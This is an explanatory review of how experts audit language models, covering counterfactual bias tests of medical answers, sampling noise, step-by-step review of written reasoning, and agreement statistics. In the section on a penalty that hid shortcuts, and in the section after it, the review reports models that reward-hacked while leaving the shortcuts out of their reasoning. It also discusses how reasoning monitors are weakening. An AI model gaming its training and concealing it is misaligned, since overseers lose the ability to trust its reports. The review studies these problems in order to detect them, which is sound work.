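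Those models are long obsolete, but two of the paper's rules still apply. The editors worked without looking at a model's answers, so that the questions would not be tailored to one model's quirks. Gardner and colleagues also warn that a contrast set can reveal a failure but cannot confirm that a model is sound, because nobody can write every possible edit. Their scoring method is harder to apply to medical advice. Their experts settled the right answer in advance, so a program could mark the replies. Medical advice rarely has one right wording, so experts have to judge it after the model has replied.

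An auditor must also decide which details to change. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) watched six researchers look for failures in a program that labels sentences as positive or negative. All six had studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years, and they thought aloud as they worked. They started from known weaknesses, such as stereotypes, sarcasm and negation. When they found a failure, they guessed at the cause and wrote more sentences to test the guess. One of them saw the program label "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected that the happy first half had outweighed the unhappy second half.

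The team turned these habits into fill-in templates for AdaTest++, a tool in which a language model drafts the test sentences. Six industry practitioners then used it for half an hour each and found about 0.8 failures a minute, 37% of them directly through the templates. Nobody worked without the templates, so it is unclear how much they helped. One failure was in effect a counterfactual pair, in which the program rated being born into a wealthy family as positive and being born into a poor one as negative. A reader could reasonably defend those labels. Rastogi and colleagues had added a "not sure" button for such cases, and reviewers of medical answers need one too.

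### The EquityMedQA study

The largest of these studies of medical answers comes from Google. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, built EquityMedQA, seven sets of medical questions designed to draw out biased answers. They tried it on Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model of 2023. The reviewers were 11 physicians, 9 health equity experts from fields such as epidemiology and social work, and 262 members of the public. Together they produced 17,099 ratings, using three rubrics:

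- **Independent:** the reviewer reads one answer and reports significant bias, minor bias or none.
- **Pairwise:** the reviewer reads two answers to the same question, usually from Med-PaLM 2 and its predecessor, and picks the more biased one or declares a tie.
- **Counterfactual:** the reviewer reads the answers to two questions that differ in details such as race, sex or location. She says whether the ideal answers would differ, how the actual answers differ, and whether the two together indicate bias.

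A reviewer who reports bias also chooses from a list of types, such as stereotyped language, failure to correct a prejudiced question, or advice that could lead a doctor to withhold care from one group.

The independent ratings suggest that the EquityMedQA questions elicited biased answers, as intended. Equity experts reported bias in 12.6% of answers to these questions, compared with 3.0% of answers to ordinary health questions. In the pairwise comparisons, the physicians and equity experts mostly declared ties, and otherwise tended to favour Med-PaLM 2 over the older model.

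For the counterfactual rubric, the team wrote 123 pairs by hand and had Med-PaLM 2 generate 200 more. Many of these pairs change more than one detail. One hand-written pair has a question about breast cancer risk for a White woman and another for a Black man. In one generated pair, a Middle Eastern patient with heart failure asks about a transplant in the first question, and a mixed-race, elderly, non-binary patient asks about one in the second. Age can matter for a transplant, so a difference between those answers could reflect sound medical reasoning, prejudice or both. Varied pairs help reviewers find problems, but pairs that change several details can't show which one the model responded to.

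The team lost 21 of the hand-written pairs to a data-processing error. Three physicians and three equity experts judged each of the remaining 102. Physicians reported bias in 12.7% of their judgements (95% confidence interval 9.2–16.0%) and equity experts in 18.3% (14.1–22.9%). The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the hand-written pairs came from only eight templates and the team calculated the intervals as if the pairs were unrelated. Equity experts reported bias at a similar rate on the generated pairs, and physicians at a lower rate.

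### How far the reviewers agreed

Reviewers in the same group mostly reported bias in different pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement, was slightly negative for the physicians. Randolph's kappa, another agreement coefficient in the paper's appendix, was much higher.

| 102 pairs, three reviewers per group | Physicians | Health equity experts |
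|---|---|---|
| Judgements reporting bias | 12.7% | 18.3% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.113 | 0.107 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.503 | 0.464 |
| Pairs where at least one reviewer saw bias | 38 | 41–46 |
| Pairs where at least two did | 1 | 5–15 |

The last two rows are calculated from the paper's figures and do not appear in the paper itself. Physicians objected to 38 of the 102 pairs, and a second physician shared the objection in only one of them. If the physicians had made the same number of objections at random, two or more of them would have objected to the same pair in four or five cases.

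Both coefficients are calculated from the same ratings, but they correct for chance differently. Any two physicians gave the same verdict about 75% of the time, and Randolph's kappa compares this with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Alpha accounts for how rarely the physicians reported bias. Nearly all of their agreement was that a pair showed no bias, and people who rarely report bias will agree most of the time by chance.

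Pfohl and colleagues conclude that reliability depends on the choice of coefficient, and that low agreement doesn't necessarily mean poor ratings when the task is complex and the reviewers have different backgrounds. They also say the counterfactual rubric needs more work. The point about backgrounds is fair for comparisons between physicians and the public, but less convincing for three physicians answering a yes-or-no question about the same two texts. The 12.7% is a usable estimate of how often a physician will object to a pair, but a developer can't use it to identify which pairs to fix.

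Counting only the pairs on which most reviewers agree can also miss errors. In a separate test with five physicians and five equity experts, Med-PaLM 2 repeated a misconception about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients. Only one reviewer in each group noticed, so a majority vote would have cleared the answer.

### Why the judgement is hard

To judge whether a pair of answers shows bias, a reviewer must first decide whether the answers differ and whether they should, and the reviewers disagreed about both. When asked whether the ideal answers would differ (yes, no or unsure), two physicians agreed about 64% of the time and two equity experts about 50%. When asked to choose among four descriptions of how the actual answers differed, physicians agreed 44% of the time and equity experts 35%. Reviewers could see both answers, but they still had to decide whether an extra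 sentence about seeing a doctor was new content or just different wording, and the rubric has no rule for this.

Medical experts often disagree about whether the answers should differ. For example, older formulas for kidney function included an adjustment for Black patients that newer ones omit, so a physician who learned an older formula may think the two answers should differ. Equity experts were more likely than physicians to say that the ideal answers differed, perhaps because they gave more weight to patients' circumstances.

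When reviewers thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported bias more often if the actual answers differed in content, as one would expect. When they thought the ideal answers differed, their reports of bias had no clear relationship to whether the actual answers differed. They seem to have had no shared way of judging whether answers that should differ did so in the right way. They also worked quickly, taking a median of just over a minute per item across all the rating tasks.

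A language model normally picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so it can give two different answers to the same question. If it recommends an opioid to one patient and not to the other, even a perfect reviewer may not be able to tell whether the reason is the patient's race or chance.

### Measuring the noise

The remedy is to ask the same question repeatedly and measure how often the answer changes. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented medical cases ten times each through a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5. For each case, the model made six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7% of decisions. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across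 six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

An auditor can't simply subtract this baseline from the rate at which paired answers differ. Let p₁ be the chance that the model recommends a drug to the first patient and p₂ the chance that it recommends the drug to the second. Two runs for the same patient disagree with probability f = 2p(1 − p). One run for each patient disagrees with probability

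d = ½(f₁ + f₂) + (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose the model recommends an opioid for one patient in 50% of runs and for the other in 60%. Two runs for the first patient disagree 50% of the time, and two runs for the second disagree 48% of the time, which gives an average baseline of 49%. Runs for different patients disagree 50% of the time. The ten-point gap in treatment raises the rate of disagreement by only one point, which an auditor would easily miss. A rate of disagreement between patients that is no higher than the baseline is therefore not evidence that the model is fair.

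Counting how many disagreements favour each patient works much better. In 1,000 cases like this one, with one run per patient, the two answers would differ in about 500. Around 300 of those would favour the second patient and 200 the first, an imbalance that chance would almost never produce. The count can still miss a bias that favours one group in some cases and the other group in others. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running both versions several times in mixed order, reporting each decision separately beside its own baseline, testing the direction of the disagreements, and stating the model's settings.

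One of those settings is the temperature, which controls randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. This eliminated contradictory answers in three of the four models that the team ran on its own computer, but a model on an outside company's servers still contradicted its own answers 2.3% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the audit measures. If a patient's race moves the chance of a recommendation from 49% to 51%, users will hardly notice at a higher temperature, but at zero the answer may flip every time.

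Pfohl and colleagues took one answer per question at temperature zero. This removed most of the randomness from their paired answers, but they can't say how often users would see the same differences. They also can't rule out that some other trivial rewording would have changed the answer just as much. They leave repeated sampling to future work.

Auditors could measure the baseline during the expert review by mixing in pairs of answers to an identical question. Reviewers would first compare the answers without seeing the questions or any mention of the patient's identity. If they found different content in 30% of these pairs and 33% of the race-swapped ones, most of the differences in the race-swapped pairs would be noise. The drawback is that reviewers would have more to read.

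### Recent audits

*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2025) applied the same counterfactual rubric to GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. Three palliative care physicians judged 84 pairs of answers about dying patients. In one pair, a doctor asks whether to prescribe opioids to a patient in severe pain, who is 30 in one version and 90 in the other. In 91% of their judgements, the physicians said the ideal answers should not differ.

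The physicians reported bias in 26% of judgements, most often because an answer might lead a doctor to withhold care. The share of pairs that counted as biased was 15% by majority vote and 57% if one objection was enough. One physician objected to 33 of the 84 pairs and another to only 13, even though all three had attended a session to standardise their grading. Agreement was about as low as in the Google study, with an alpha of 0.09. Akhras and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the rubric may be at fault or that the physicians, who trained in different countries, may see bias differently. The paper's headline finding that GPT-4o perpetuates bias depends on a rate that nearly quadruples when one objection is enough instead of a majority. The team also took only one answer per question, at temperature zero.

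Other recent audits have replaced the reviewers with a script that records the model's decision. For *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), Young and Matthews swapped the patient's gender and first name in 9,346 emergency cases and had five models rate how urgent each case was. The rating changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. Gemini 3 Flash changed its rating in 11.7% of pairs, but in only 0.4% of cases when the same case was run again, so the swap did affect its ratings. The highest rate, from Nemotron 3 Super, is harder to interpret because the changes went in both directions almost equally and the baseline came from a different model. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a clearer bias, giving the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man when its ratings differed.

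The same two researchers got a different result for pain treatment. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Young and Matthews tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on cases that varied the patient's race and sex. They used the same random seed for both versions of a case, so that the model's random choices began from the same point, and they also measured the noise. In the larger of their two experiments, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a difference after they corrected for the number of tests. The models differed far more from each other, giving the same white male patient the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model.

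This is fairly strong evidence that these models rated pain equally. The evidence about opioids is weaker, since the smaller experiment could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The two audits don't necessarily conflict, because they covered different decisions and mostly different models.

A script can repeat a question thousands of times, which no panel of physicians could do, but it reads only the rating or the dose. It would miss a model that gave both patients the same opioid but warned only one about addiction. It would be sensible to use the script to find cases where the gap between the paired answers exceeds the noise, and to have experts read the full answers in those cases and in a random sample of the rest.

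## Expert review of a language model's written reasoning

An expert can check each step of a language model's written reasoning. This can reveal mistakes that a comparison of final answers would miss because the model's answer was right. The review gives weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, because written reasoning does not always reflect the model's actual process.

### Marking the steps

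First the auditor has to split the text into pieces small enough to judge. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) had the model begin each step with the word "Step" and used a program to split the text at those points. Reasoning written without such an instruction may double back and repeat itself for pages, so the auditor has to split it by paragraph or by claim, and two people may well split it differently.

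The expert then receives the case, the numbered steps and a rubric. Most of what she finds will fall under one of five headings.

| Fault | What it means |
|---|---|
| Factual error | A general claim is wrong, such as a drug's usual dose |
| Invalid inference | The step does not follow from the evidence and the steps before it |
| Omission | Something that a sound conclusion needs is missing, such as a dangerous alternative diagnosis |
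| Invented evidence | The step cites a finding about this patient that is not in the case |
| Mismatch | The final answer differs from the conclusion of the steps |

Factual errors are the easiest to define. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* counts a step as wrong if it contains at least one claim that is incorrect or that established knowledge does not support. Reviewers broke each step into single claims and looked them up in medical references. They judged every step independently, which keeps the marking simple but inflates the total, because a false claim repeated in four steps counts as four errors. It helps to record where each mistake first appears.

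Inferences take more judgement to review. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* that clinical reasoning is often probabilistic, so a step has to be clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point, not logically certain. The model may also go beyond the record if it presents the result as an inference. For example, "he is probably dehydrated" may be a fair reading of a case, but "his blood test shows dehydration" is invented evidence if there was no blood test.

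To mark omissions, the expert needs a list of what a good answer to the case must cover, preferably one clinicians wrote beforehand. Jiang and colleagues would give full credit to reasoning that takes a different route but covers the same decisions. Their rubric scores each quality from 1 to 5 and has a separate flag for errors that endanger the patient. They have not yet tested whether two clinicians using it would give the same scores.

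Some schemes also have a category for redundant steps. One of the tests in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) includes redundancy alongside invalid steps and missing conditions. Redundancy wastes the reader's time but is usually less serious than the other five faults.

### A right answer with wrong steps

Suppose the patient is a 70-year-old man with high blood pressure, diabetes, and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The model is asked whether he should take an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots. Doctors commonly use a points score to decide. Age 65 to 74 adds one point, age 75 or over adds two, and high blood pressure and diabetes add one each. Guidelines recommend the drug for men with two points or more. The model correctly recommends it and writes these steps.

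| The model's step | The expert's mark |
|---|---|
| 1. He has atrial fibrillation, high blood pressure and diabetes. | Sound |
| 2. His age adds two points. | Factual error: it adds one |
| 3. The other two conditions add one each, so he has four points. | Follows from step 2, but the total should be three |
| 4. His kidney tests are normal, so the standard dose is safe. | Invented evidence: the case has no kidney tests |
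| 5. Four points is above the threshold, so he should take the drug. | Sound inference from a wrong total |

The expert would also note an omission, since no step addresses the patient's risk of bleeding. Counting every repetition would give three factual errors, in steps 2, 3 and 5, though the model made only one mistake about the score.

That mistake did no harm here because three points are enough to recommend the drug. It could matter for a 70-year-old man with no other risk factors. He has one point, which leaves more room for judgement, but the model would give him two and recommend the drug outright. The error in step 4 may be more dangerous, because the right dose of several anticoagulants depends on kidney function.

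### Reviews of GPT-4V and o3-mini

Physicians found faults in the written explanations behind about a third of the right answers given by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the model 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a diagnostic quiz. They asked it to write separate sections describing the image, giving the relevant medical knowledge, and reasoning step by step. Nine physicians, each covering one specialty, marked every section as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with the journal's answer and explanation in front of them.

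GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time. The physicians scored 77.8% without looking anything up and 95.2% when they could, and only the first score was not significantly different from the model's. But 35.5% of the model's right answers (about 60 of 169) came with an explanation that was flawed in at least one section. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the right answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified a severe form of syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, came from the same disease.

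Not all of these flaws were serious, since "partially correct" could mean that a description left out minor details. The rubric also defined "incorrect" reasoning as badly flawed reasoning that led to an incorrect conclusion, so a physician who followed it could never give the lowest mark to the reasoning behind a right answer, however bad it was. An audit meant to find bad reasoning behind right answers needs a rubric that rates the reasoning separately from the final answer.

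The true rate of flaws could also be higher than 35.5%. Physicians who answered more of the questions correctly tended to find more flaws, and one of the nine found none. There were only nine physicians, each in a different specialty, so this could reflect differences between specialties as well as between reviewers. Most questions had only one reviewer. A second physician marked the 34 internal medicine cases, and the two physicians' agreement beyond chance was moderate for the image descriptions (kappa 0.47) and better for the reasoning (0.70).

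Mathematicians found a different kind of gap in the reasoning of o3-mini, an OpenAI model since superseded. For Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores* (2025), fourteen mathematicians read 29 of the model's unedited reasoning texts on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. OpenAI had run the tests and supplied the texts. The model reached the right answer in thirteen of the texts, but in a substantial minority of those it had in effect guessed part of the solution, which Epoch AI calls "cheesing". In one problem, it formed a correct conjecture from informal reasoning and used it without trying to prove it. Guessing can work on FrontierMath because each answer is a number or formula that a program checks. It is a fault when the user needs a proof, though it may not be when she needs only the answer.

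About 75% of the texts also contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms and formulas. Only about seven texts had none, so at least five or six of the 13 right answers came from texts with hallucinations. The mathematicians still thought the model was very knowledgeable. Many of its errors evidently did not affect the result, and counting faulty steps would not have distinguished them from the errors that ruined a solution.

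### Reviews of newer models

Newer models write much more convincing reasoning. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. The models had to request test results one at a time before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall. For the 17 models that disclosed their full reasoning, the researchers also scored the text on a ten-point scale adapted from one for clinicians' reasoning. The average was 8.2, 91% of the texts met the threshold for high-quality reasoning proposed in earlier research, and invented information was rare.

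The models' main weakness was failing to request enough information. In the last of three rounds, they obtained only about 26% of the available results and often settled on a diagnosis without seeing the genetic tests that determine treatment. A reviewer who reads only the reasoning steps can easily miss this, because each step may follow from the evidence the model has. The reviewer also needs a list of the evidence the model could have requested.

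Braitsch and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.56) between reasoning scores and accuracy across the models, although their summary describes the two as unrelated. Models with better reasoning scores tended to be more accurate, with some clear exceptions. The team scored the reasoning with an automated judge validated against one haematologist, so the scores are weaker evidence than a panel's would be.

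*MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) reports a clinician review of a model that the Nigerian organisation HelpMum adapted from Google's open Gemma 4 to diagnose problems in mothers and children. Two clinicians each reviewed the same 35 cases, answering eight questions about every case. The team had chosen mostly failures, and an automated evaluator had marked 25 of the 35 diagnoses wrong. The clinicians could see the evaluator's verdicts throughout.

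| Question | Clinician 1: yes | Clinician 2: yes | Both: yes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the automatic verdict | 26 | 33 | 26 | 0.298 |
| Overthinking | 15 | 12 | 7 | 0.222 |
| Underthinking | 13 | 3 | 1 | −0.017 |
| Missed critical information | 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.045 |
| Wrong weight given to a finding | 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.048 |
| Invented finding | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Final answer consistent with reasoning | 26 | 34 | 25 | −0.054 |

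The eighth question was a rating of clinical acceptability from 1 to 5, with a kappa of 0.203. Overthinking, with a kappa of 0.222, had the paper's most concrete definition. To mark it, a clinician had to quote a passage showing that the model went through the same candidate diagnoses at least three times without new information. Even so, the two clinicians agreed in only 22 of the 35 cases. For the rarer faults, kappa shows little more than that the clinicians never marked the same fault in the same case.

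One clinician disputed nine verdicts of "wrong" and the other disputed two, but neither disputed any of the ten verdicts of "right". The evaluator may have been too strict, but reviewers who can see a verdict may also go along with it, as the business-case graders seem to have done. Adewuyi and colleagues list a blinded review among the next experiments.

The acceptability ratings are more troubling. Clinician 2 gave 29 of the cases a 4 or 5, but could have considered at most 12 of the 35 diagnoses right, including the two whose verdicts the clinician disputed. So at least 17 cases got a high rating despite a diagnosis the clinician accepted was wrong.

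The clinicians disagreed in ten cases about whether the final answer matched the reasoning. Long reasoning often has no single conclusion. One of the model's texts, about a newborn slow to pass its first stool, concluded that a temporary plug in the bowel fitted the findings better than Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerves. It then alternated between the two diagnoses and gave Hirschsprung disease as the final answer, which was wrong. One clinician could fairly call that a mismatch, while another could cite the later passages as support for the answer.

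A program can check part of a model's written reasoning. In 94 of 434 cases, the model's first attempt ended without a usable answer, nearly always because it had reached the length limit. Adewuyi and colleagues searched those texts for phrases such as "let's go with" and found a stated diagnosis in 75. When the model then had to give an answer, it gave the same diagnosis in 67 of the 75. An expert would still have to look at the other eight, because a change in diagnosis can be harmless or serious. In one case, the model dropped only the cause of a haemorrhage, but the evaluator accepted the fuller diagnosis and rejected the shorter one.

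### Which texts experts read

Auditors tend to spend experts' limited time on wrong answers. In *CARF*, Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026) had a model decide which of 3,833 scientific articles belonged in a review of research on causes of death, and explain each decision. Experts corrected the reasoning in the 1,346 cases where the decision differed from the verified one. They did not read the other 2,487 explanations, which the team used unedited, along with the corrected ones, to train a smaller model. If even a tenth of those unread explanations contained a wrong step despite the correct decision, the smaller model would have learned from nearly 250 bad examples.

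In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, a language model labelled the steps first. Reviewers then checked every text with a wrong final answer, but for right answers they checked only a random sample of 100 questions, about 400 steps. Random sampling is a reasonable way to reduce the reviewers' work, and it lets the auditor estimate how often right answers rest on faulty steps, which Agarwal and colleagues' design does not allow.

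### Testing whether a step affects the answer

An expert who marks a step as wrong has found a mistake in the text. To show that the mistake caused the answer, someone has to change the step and see whether the answer changes too. Jiang and colleagues likewise say that their scores describe only the reasoning a model expresses, and that a causal claim needs a separate experiment that alters the evidence or the reasoning.

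For the patient with atrial fibrillation, the test would go like this:

1. Keep the model's text up to the faulty step, and delete everything after it so that the old total does not carry over.
2. Correct the step, so that an age of 70 adds one point.
3. Have the model continue from there to a final answer, many times.
4. Do the same with the original step, and with a version that has different wording but the same mistake.
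5. Compare how often the model recommends the drug in each version.

The reworded version shows how much the answer changes merely because someone has edited the text. Correcting the step for this man lowers his total from four to three, so a model that follows its own arithmetic perfectly would still recommend the drug. The man with no other risk factors is a better test. If the model recommends the drug for him in 90 of 100 runs with the original step, 88 with the reworded one and 35 with the corrected one, the step clearly affects the recommendation. If all three counts are near 90, the model probably reached its answer in some other way, or it detected the edit and went back to its original figure.

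In 2023, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler test, in which they cut the reasoning short and had the model answer at once. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its steps, it did not depend on those steps. By their measure, a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) depended on its reasoning more than smaller or larger models did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examines whether that pattern holds for other models ("chain of thought", or CoT, is the usual term for written reasoning). As the title implies, a low score for dependence on the reasoning need not mean that the text is misleading. A strong model may be able to answer an easy question without writing any steps, and the steps it does write can still be a sound explanation.

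Tests with planted hints change the question rather than the reasoning. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* calls a well-known 2023 study of this kind, by Turpin and colleagues, observational because nobody edited the model's text. Such a study can show that something influenced the answer without appearing in the written steps, but not whether the steps that did appear had any effect.

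Editing a model's reasoning requires the full text, which companies do not always provide. Braitsch and colleagues had to leave the GPT-5 and Gemini models out of their review of reasoning because these provided only summaries. An expert can mark mistakes in a summary, but the summary may have introduced them, and correcting them does not change the underlying reasoning. With these models, an auditor has to change the question instead of the reasoning.

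### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can also change what a model writes without improving what it does. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed a small run, not part of any released model, that applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). The shortcuts are a form of "reward hacking", which means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

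An expert who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. The relevant sentence had disappeared, and everything that remained could have been true. A reviewer can mark an omission only if she has some other way of knowing what is missing.

This was one small run, but Google also did a similar one in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run.

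Models can leave shortcuts out of their written reasoning even without such a penalty. In experiments described in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), models learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks and in most cases almost never mentioned it. In the same paper, training models to use their reasoning more effectively made it more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off.

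### Whether written reasoning is still useful evidence

*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) challenges treating a model's written reasoning as an explanation. It estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using written reasoning also presented it as a way to interpret the model. The share was 38% among medical AI papers, though that sample was small (16 of 42 papers).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, accepts that nobody should take a model's written reasoning at face value but rejects the conclusion that it is useless. Experiments in METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) suggest that the reasoning may contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR compares written reasoning to a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning. On this view, most safety work does not need the reasoning to be completely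 faithful in every situation.

A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* gives a reason to expect written reasoning to be more faithful on hard tasks. A hint is so easy to use that the model doesn't need to write about it, but the model may be unable to complete a long chain of dependent steps without writing them down. If so, the mathematicians' reviews would be better evidence of how a model reached its answer than many of the medical ones. A model probably can't work through a long FrontierMath calculation without notes, but it may recognise a rash at once and compose the reasons afterwards.

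METR and the commenter are probably right, provided that the auditor checks the text against what the model does. A written admission is a good lead because it gives the auditor something to test. If a model writes that it chose an option because the question seemed to hint at it, the auditor can remove the hint and run the question again. The lack of an admission is much weaker evidence. Google's researchers found the unmentioned shortcuts by looking at the solutions, and an auditor of medical answers can similarly change the patient's details and compare the advice.

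Relying on the text may also become less justified over time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Cheng adds that Gemini models are unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and that nobody knew this about Gemini 3.1 Pro at its release because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist. An auditor should therefore repeat the behavioural checks for each new model, even if the last one's reasoning passed them.

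## How far experts agree and how to measure it

A mark on a model's written reasoning or a note about an image pair is one expert's judgement, and another expert might not have made it. The skin-cancer audit combined two dermatologists' notes into its attribute scores, so the scores could not show whether both had noted an attribute in the same pairs. An agreement statistic can measure how far the two experts' judgements match.

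### Five ways to measure agreement

Percent agreement is the share of cases to which two reviewers give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance when both reviewers give most cases the same label. If two physicians each call 90% of answers sound and independently choose the other 10% at random, they will agree on 82% of answers on average.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

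κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The chance agreement, pₑ, is how often the reviewers would agree if each assigned labels at their usual rate but without regard to the case. For a yes-or-no question, pₑ is the product of the two reviewers' rates of "yes" plus the product of their rates of "no". Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, and the two physicians above would have a kappa of 0.

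James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sorts agreement statistics by the kind of data they suit. Five of them cover most expert audits.

| Statistic | What it measures | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Share of identical labels | As a plain figure beside one of the others |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | Two reviewers, unordered categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement | Any number of reviewers, missing ratings, categories or scales |
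| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases | Numerical scores |
| Gwet's AC1 | Agreement beyond chance, with a different estimate of chance | Categories where one label is very common |

On an ordered scale, alpha can give large disagreements more weight than small ones. The ICC has two versions, one for a single reviewer's score and one for the average of several reviewers' scores.

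Researchers have not settled on a minimum acceptable level of agreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a kappa above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong, while other researchers distrust any alpha below 0.67. James recommends reporting a confidence interval and warns that high agreement shows only that reviewers are consistent. Reviewers may all be following a bad guideline, and a tight deadline can push them towards the same superficial judgement.

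### Failure categories in multilingual arithmetic

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, set out to measure how often language models show "compositional collapse". In this fault, a model notices a necessary part of a problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, and then drops or misuses it. Twelve models answered 22 word problems, each in nine of eleven languages, which gave 2,316 usable records. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, checked each answer for collapse and two other faults, including "drift", in which the early steps are right and a later error spreads through the rest. By this measure, collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models.

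Beesetty then checked the judge against people. One native speaker of each of the eleven languages took part, and together they read a total of 179 answers and marked whether each final answer was right. For wrong answers, they also marked whether the model had collapsed, meaning that it identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. The reviewers and the judge agreed almost perfectly on whether the answers were right, with a kappa of 0.932. The reviewers' and the judge's verdicts on collapse, for the 142 answers that the reviewers considered wrong, were as follows.

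| | Reviewer: collapse | Reviewer: no collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Judge: no collapse | 14 | 34 |

They agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 answers, so pₒ = 72/142 = 0.507. The judge found collapse in 94 answers (66.2%) and the reviewers in 52 (36.6%). The chance agreement is therefore

pₑ = 0.662 × 0.366 + 0.338 × 0.634 = 0.457

and kappa is

κ = (0.5070 − 0.4567) / (1 − 0.4567) = 0.093

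A figure this close to zero could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply, or that the judge applied it differently from people. To find out which, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers without seeing the earlier labels. The second reviewers marked 21 answers as unclear. On the other 121, the two people agreed with a kappa of 0.659, while neither person's kappa with the judge was above 0.094. If every "unclear" counted as a yes, the two people's kappa would still be 0.467.

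So people could apply the category fairly consistently, and the problem lay with the judge. Beesetty identified four differences between its instructions and the reviewers':

- The judge's definition covered details that the model had "noticed or invented", while the reviewers' covered only noticed ones.
- The judge had to look for evidence of every fault in every answer, which may encourage finding something. The reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question.
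- The reviewers saw an example of collapse, and the judge did not.
- The judge had instructions to assess each answer against the answer key.

When the same model received the reviewers' instructions word for word, its kappa with the second reviewers rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the same 106 answers. Its new verdicts agreed with its earlier ones at just 0.197. The wording of the instructions therefore accounts for most of the gap, though the experiment can't show which of the four differences mattered most.

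Checking the judge against another model could have been misleading, because two models can agree as a result of sharing the same flawed instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working from the original instructions, agreed with the judge at 0.333 on the 121 answers and with the two people at 0.064 and 0.090. The same caution applies to the 0.659, because both sets of reviewers had the same definition and example. It shows that people read those instructions alike, but people with a different example might have classified some answers differently.

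### What the disagreements exposed

The judge alone found collapse in 56 answers, and the reviewers alone found it in 14. Beesetty broke the figures down by language and found that the gap came almost entirely from Telugu, Swahili and Bengali. This breakdown led to two problems about spotted puppies.

In the English version, each of one owner's dogs has "13 puppies with spots". The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots. In the answer key, 801 of 900 animals (89%) have spots, but the translated text supports only 99 (11%). No model got either problem right in Bengali or Chinese, and most gave the answer that the faulty text supported. The judge, which had the answer key, found collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese answers in the sample. The first reviewers found it in 4, and the second reviewers found it in 8. One of the second reviewers wrote, without prompting, that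 the model had treated the puppies as unspotted because the problem did not mention spots.

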